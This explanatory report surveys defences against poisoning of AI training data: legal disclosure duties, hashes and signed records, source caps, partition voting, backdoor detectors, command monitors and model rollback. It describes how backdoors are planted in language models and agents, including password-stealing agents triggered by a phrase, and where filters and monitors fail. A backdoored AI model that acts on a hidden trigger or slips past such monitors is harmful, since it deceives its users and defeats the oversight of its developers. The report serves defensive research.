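Open developers can share the work of checking data. Essential AI used 90,000 GPU-hours once to produce its labels, then published them for anyone to use. But those who rely on shared labels also inherit their mistakes. The publisher of a free dataset may also lack the means to repair it alone, as LAION says of itself. LAION depended on partners for the fingerprints.

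A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own documents can afford to read them all. At the rates in *Finding Errors Is Not Enough*, checking 10,000 short documents would cost about €17,900, plus €5,200 for guidelines, training and supervision. If doctors at €100 an hour do the annotators' work, the total rises to about €67,000. The €5,200 is the same for 100 documents as for 10,000, so a small firm with few documents pays more per document. Neither the hospital nor the firm can check the base model's pretraining data, which the developer has usually not published. They have to trust the developer or pay to test the finished model.

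### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places the strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions and medical devices. According to *Envenenar la IA* in the Spanish newspaper Segre, Article 10 requires providers to follow data-governance practices that cover where the data came from and how they were collected. Article 15(5), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, explicitly requires measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, but only "where appropriate".

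Neither article applies to these systems yet. The rules were due to start on August 2, 2026, but that July the European Union postponed them with an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Leaseurope, a federation of leasing companies, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into products. Medical devices belong to the second group, according to the National Law Review, so hospitals will wait longest for this protection.

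Providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have a separate duty to publish a summary of their training content. The chapter containing this duty has applied since August 2, 2025, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, and the amendment did not postpone it.

California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. According to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026), the summary must include the data's sources, the dates of collection, and whether the data contain copyrighted or personal material. Elon Musk's xAI sued to stop the law, and in March 2026 a federal judge refused to block it while the case continues. But Lawfare reports that the judge saw "a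 distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win its free-speech claim, and the refusal is now before an appeals court.

A published summary of training data can't replace an audit. A developer can truthfully disclose that it trained on Common Crawl without knowing whether 250 of the pages were poisoned, and a reader can't tell from the summary either. The figure in OpenAI's summary, "trillions of tokens", is too vague for an auditor to work out how large a sample they would need.

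Disclosure is more useful once somebody has found a fault in a dataset. When Thiel published his findings, people could tell that Stable Diffusion was affected because its use of LAION-5B was public knowledge. People can do the same for other models if developers name the datasets in their summaries instead of mentioning only publicly available web data.

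## Protections that do not depend on finding every altered example

Some protections work even if nobody can tell which examples are poisoned. The earliest ones apply before training, when a developer decides which files to accept.

### Hashes and signed records

*AI Data Security* (2025) gives official advice on this stage. The US National Security Agency wrote the guide with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, and CISA announced it on May 22, 2025 (*New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, 2025). The guide is mainly for organisations that use AI in their work, though parts of it address the companies that train the models.

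The agencies recommend that publishers attach a hash to each file and that downloaders discard any file that no longer matches its hash. This stops an attacker who buys an expired domain and swaps the pictures, but not one whose page was false from the start. Strict checking also discards harmless pictures that a site has resized or re-encoded. A perceptual hash, which tolerates such small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture to pass it. Hashes also protect only the people who check them. Two of the datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied came with hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset verified them.

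The agencies also want a signed record of every change, kept in a database that allows additions but no unrecorded edits. The original publisher signs the data, and whoever changes it later signs the new version. If the database fails a signature check, the developer should stop training and audit it. Such a record makes it hard for an employee or an intruder to alter data unnoticed, and it helps a developer trace a fault to its source. But a signature shows only who vouched for a file, and the contents may still be false. The record for a web page begins with the crawler's visit, and it can't identify who wrote the comments on the page.

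The agencies acknowledge that ordinary crawled pages have no original copy to hash and no trusted editor to catch malicious changes. They advise organisations that can't do the necessary checks not to use web-crawled datasets until better infrastructure exists. A small lab that followed this advice could hardly train a language model from scratch, since 97% of the documents available for Olmo 3 came from Common Crawl.

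### Choosing sources and comparing copies

A developer can accept data only from a list of trusted sites. This is easy to apply, and it excludes a poisoner who has just set up a website. Carlini and colleagues consider any such list ad hoc, and a site that belongs on it, such as Wikipedia, may still let strangers edit its content.

Their alternative, which the agencies adopted, is to look for agreement between sites. A developer might accept an image and its caption only if many websites carry the same pair, so a poisoner would have to control many websites. This rule would exclude anything that appears on only one site, including most new or obscure material. Content from a network of sites that repeat one another, like Pravda, would still pass. Curation pipelines also remove duplicates, so a developer would have to count the copies before that step.

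Delaying the release of a website snapshot can help where editors correct mistakes. Carlini and colleagues estimate that Wikipedia's editors revert about half of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day. Holding a snapshot for a day and applying the corrections would therefore leave about a fifth as much vandalism as holding it for five minutes. The delay would help less in languages with few moderators, or against changes that look valid to a human reader.

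Most web pages have no such editors. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of a page from successive crawls and treating newly added user posts as riskier. But this check would constantly flag posts in active, genuine discussions, and it can't be used on a page that the crawler has visited only once.

Graf and colleagues also suggest handling comments separately, either by removing them before text extraction or by filtering them separately from the rest of the page. Removing them would prevent poisoning through comments wherever the software detects a comment section, but it would also discard all the genuine comments. It can't work for forums, where the posts are the main content. A milder version gives less weight to pages that accept posts without an account. They have not tested any of these ideas. They add that website operators could require accounts or limit how fast people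 can post. WordPress runs on 85.2% of the pages with comments, so stricter default settings there might achieve more than any single developer's filter.

### Blocking known poisoning addresses

A list of addresses that serve generated text takes almost no effort to use. It would have removed the planted pages that Zhang and colleagues found in Common Crawl, but only because they had searched for those pages by address.

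A blocklist is much weaker against Poison Fountain's volunteers, because the generated pages come from the volunteers' own addresses, which may not be on any list. Zhang and colleagues also describe a program that packages poisoned code into repositories and uploads them to GitHub, where blocking Poison Fountain's own address has no effect.

The public feed may be more useful for training a classifier, because a developer can collect thousands of documents from it that the service certainly generated. LightShed used a similar approach with Nightshade's output. The classifier would need regular retraining because the generator changes often.

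### Medians, trimmed means and caps

Some training methods limit each contributor's influence, whether or not the contributor is honest. The simplest apply to ratings. Suppose ten customers give a product four 2s, four 3s and two 4s, and then three fake customers each give it a 5. The mean rises from 2.8 to 3.3. The median, the middle rating when all are in order, stays at 3. A trimmed mean, which here drops the three highest and three lowest ratings before averaging, rises from about 2.8 to 3.1.

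The median is a poor choice when honest people disagree sharply. If six customers give a product a 1 and five give it a 5, the median is 1. Adding two fake 5s raises the median to 5, while the mean rises only from 2.8 to 3.2.

Chatbot developers usually can't average several people's ratings of an answer, because only the person who asked the question rates it. In Hillel and colleagues' simulation, the attacker rated answers to prompts he had written. A developer could show each answer to several other raters, but would have to pay them.

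A cap limits how much data the developer takes from any one source. With at most five votes per account, the 200 poisoned votes in that simulation would have required 40 accounts. With at most ten pages per website, 250 poisoned documents would have to come from at least 25 websites. Caps do little against planted comments, which are already scattered over thousands of sites. Caps also restrict large honest contributors, so a developer would probably want to exempt Wikipedia. The developer must also decide whether to count a platform with a million blogs as a single source or count each blog separately.

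### Partition voting

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a method with a proven limit on how much any one training example can affect an answer. The developer uses a hash of each example's content to assign it to one of several separate parts, trains one model on each part, and has the models vote on every answer. Adding or removing an example therefore changes only one part of the data and at most one vote on each answer.

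Suppose 49 models vote on whether an email is spam, and "spam" wins by 35 to 14. In the worst case, each poisoned part switches one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. Ten poisoned parts leave a result of 25 to 24, and "spam" still wins. With 11 it could lose by 24 to 25. In general, the answer is safe against

(n₁ − n₂) / 2

poisoned parts, rounded down, where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up. Here this is 21/2, or 10. (If ties go to the runner-up, the lead has to be one vote larger.) Ten added examples can poison at most ten parts. Changing an existing example can affect two, because the old version leaves one part and the new version may join another.

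The proof holds whatever the poison looks like, so it avoids the problem with the hats on cats. The method is less accurate, though, because each model is trained on so little data. Levine and Feizi split CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs, into 50 parts. The models were right 56% of the time individually and 70% when they voted, while a single network trained on all the photographs can exceed 90%. For at least half of the test pictures, the vote was correct and guaranteed to stay correct if up to nine training photographs were added or removed. When they split the data into 250 parts, the vote's accuracy fell to 56% and the guarantee covered only five photographs.

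The loss of accuracy nearly disappears if poisoners can change only the labels, because every model can then learn general features from all the pictures and use only its own share of the labels. With 1,000 parts, this version kept an accuracy of 89%, and for at least half of the pictures it tolerated 392 flipped labels. Ratings of a chatbot's answers are somewhat similar when the developer chose the prompts, since users then supply only the votes.

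### Why voting is impractical for large language models

To guarantee that 250 poisoned documents can't change an answer, a developer needs more than 500 models, each trained on a separate share of the data, even if all the models give the same answer. Dividing Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion training tokens among 501 models gives each about 12 billion. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with roughly 600 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Training all 501 needn't take more computing power than training one large model, but every answer requires running all of them.

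Text is also harder to vote on than a spam label, because changing one word changes what should follow. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, have the models vote on each token before any of them continues. They fine-tuned 500 copies of a 1-billion-parameter model to choose software tools, each on a separate set of 100 examples. For the median request, a poisoner would have to alter at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to make the vote produce a different valid command. On a single processor, the time per answer rose from 0.3 seconds to 150 seconds. Running all the copies in parallel would restore the speed but require far more hardware.

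The guarantees for ordinary text cover only a few tokens. With preference data split into 20 parts, the best method guaranteed that one poisoned example could not change about the first eight tokens of an answer. Against nine poisoned examples, it guaranteed about one token. Ruling out one particular harmful answer is easier, and those guarantees typically covered 20 tokens or more against a single poisoned example.

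Voting seems to work better in practice than the proofs guarantee. In Ghitu and Wicker's tests, an attack that poisoned 10% of the preferences succeeded up to 48.9% of the time on a single model, but never more than 6% of the time on 20 voting models. Voting may also make simple backdoors harder to plant. If each model needs 100 to 250 poisoned documents regardless of how much clean data it has, poisoning 49 models would take about 5,000 to 12,000. This is an inference from separate experiments, and nobody has tested it at this scale.

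Ghitu and Wicker's guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 copies start from the same pretrained model, so if that model already has a backdoor, they may all vote for the output it triggers.

### More clean training

The agencies' guide recommends adding enough clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, so that the model "forgets" it. Five months later, Souly and colleagues reported that extra clean data barely reduced the success of a backdoor attack, which undercuts the advice for backdoors. The advice still makes sense for a false claim that clean text can contradict.

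Training on clean data *after* the poison is more promising, since it slowly weakened the backdoors in the same study. But a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure how much of the backdoor remains, and so doesn't know when to stop. Souly and colleagues also cite Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, though those backdoors were not planted during pretraining.

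### Searching the finished model

A developer can look for the backdoor instead of the documents used to plant it. Lelle built a detector that adds many candidate phrases to test prompts and checks whether any of them changes the answers in an unusual way. The search doesn't have to include the exact trigger. One model, whose trigger cited a document from a numbered series, also reacted to citations of other documents in that series 96% of the time, but to similar-looking citations from other series only 17% of the time.

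The detector raised no false alarms. It caught every poisoned model when at least one candidate was close to the trigger, and 83% to 87% of them when none was. These models only chose between two labels, so a changed answer was easier to spot than it would be in a chatbot, which can go wrong in far more ways. Lelle also tried to recognise poisoned models from their parameters alone. This worked perfectly for models with 1.5 billion parameters, but did little better than guessing for models with 7 billion (an AUROC of 0.65).

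Standard benchmarks did not expose the password-stealing agents that Pallakonda and colleagues built, but raising the temperature did. A higher temperature makes a model choose less likely tokens more often. At a moderately high temperature, one poisoned agent issued the malicious command on 1.28% of requests without the trigger. At that rate, a tester who recognises the command as malicious would have about a 98% chance of detecting it within 300 requests.

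They also tested a monitor that checks each command before the agent runs it. A small classifier screens all commands and passes the most suspicious to a language model, which reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies them. The monitor caught every malicious command and wrongly blocked 1.73% of legitimate ones, with an average delay of about half a second. All the malicious commands were the same upload, so the test doesn't show how well the monitor would catch others. The monitor limits the harm without removing the backdoor, and it can't prevent harm from what a chatbot tells its user.

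### Removal, and the never-poisoned twin

Removal methods try to repair a model by retraining it, usually on some clean data, or by deleting parts of it. Researchers normally report the cost as the accuracy that the poisoned model loses on clean inputs. In October 2026, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, showed that this figure can mislead badly. They ran each method a second time on a never-poisoned twin, a network trained with the same settings and random seed but without the backdoor. (The benchmark software doesn't accept zero poisoned images, so each twin had up to ten, too few to plant anything.)

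The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, for four of the eight methods when the trigger was a simple patch on the image. SAU and I-BAU are unlearning methods, and fine-pruning deletes neurons before retraining.

| Method | Poisoned network | Never-poisoned twin |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |

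Fine-pruning seems to improve the poisoned network's accuracy slightly, but it lowers the accuracy of that network's clean counterpart by a point. This matters to a developer who only suspects poisoning, because the model may be clean. Seven of the eight methods lowered the clean network's accuracy by 0.13 to 5.70 points, and the eighth lowered it by 33.

Part of the problem is a setting in BackdoorBench, a widely used benchmark. Training programs normally shrink the size of their steps towards the end of a run, which improves the final accuracy. For three of the benchmark's 16 attacks, the first reduction was scheduled for after training had ended. The resulting networks were undertrained, so methods that included more training raised their accuracy, which made removing backdoors appear to have no downside. For one of these attacks, three such methods raised even the twin's accuracy by an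 average of 1.84 points. When Xu and colleagues corrected only that setting, the same methods lowered the twin's accuracy by 0.78 points. Two of the 48 defence papers they read in full relied on the faulty cases to claim that backdoors could be removed without losing accuracy.

The comparison doesn't change which method ranks best against a given attack, and it covers only small image classifiers. Removal also often failed in the same experiments. Against four other attacks, fine-tuning and two related methods removed the backdoor in only one of 69 tests. Building a never-poisoned twin of a large language model would also require paying for a second training run on data known to be clean.

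### Going back to an earlier copy

Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can go back to one from before the poisoning and continue without the bad data. This works well if the poison entered late in training. If somebody corrupted the post-training data of the largest Olmo 3 model, the developer could return to the pretrained version and repeat about nine days of work instead of 56.

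It works badly for poisoned web pages, because developers shuffle their pretraining data. If 250 poisoned documents are spread evenly through a run, the first one comes after about

1/250 = 0.4%

of training. The last copy that has seen none of them is almost untrained. Graf and colleagues warn that fixing poisoned pretraining data may require starting from scratch.

A copy of the model saved later in training may be good enough for a simple backdoor. At 40% of the run, the model has seen only 100 of the 250 poisoned documents, which was too few to plant the gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Restarting there would save 40% of the computation, and the clean training that follows should weaken whatever the model learned from them. But the developer must first find the other 150 documents, or the restarted run will learn the backdoor again. Developers could also train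 on the least trusted data last, which allows a later safe restart point but leaves less clean training to weaken the poison's effect.

### What outsiders can verify

The agencies want developers to certify that their training data contained no *known* compromised data, which a developer could truthfully do without checking for any. More usefully, the agencies say that developers should ideally describe their filtering and support it with test results. They also concede that nobody can yet prescribe precise methods for filtering web-scale data, and call such filtering "a best-effort endeavor".

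Outsiders can check little in the leading companies' public documents. OpenAI's training data summary gives the size of its data, and Anthropic's system card describes its feedback workers, but customers can't learn from either what share of planted documents the company's filters would catch. Outsiders can measure this share for Olmo 3, as Graf and colleagues did by running planted comments through its filters. A poisoner can run the same test, so companies have a legitimate reason to keep their filters private. They could still let an independent auditor plant harmless test documents in the raw data and publish only the share that got through.
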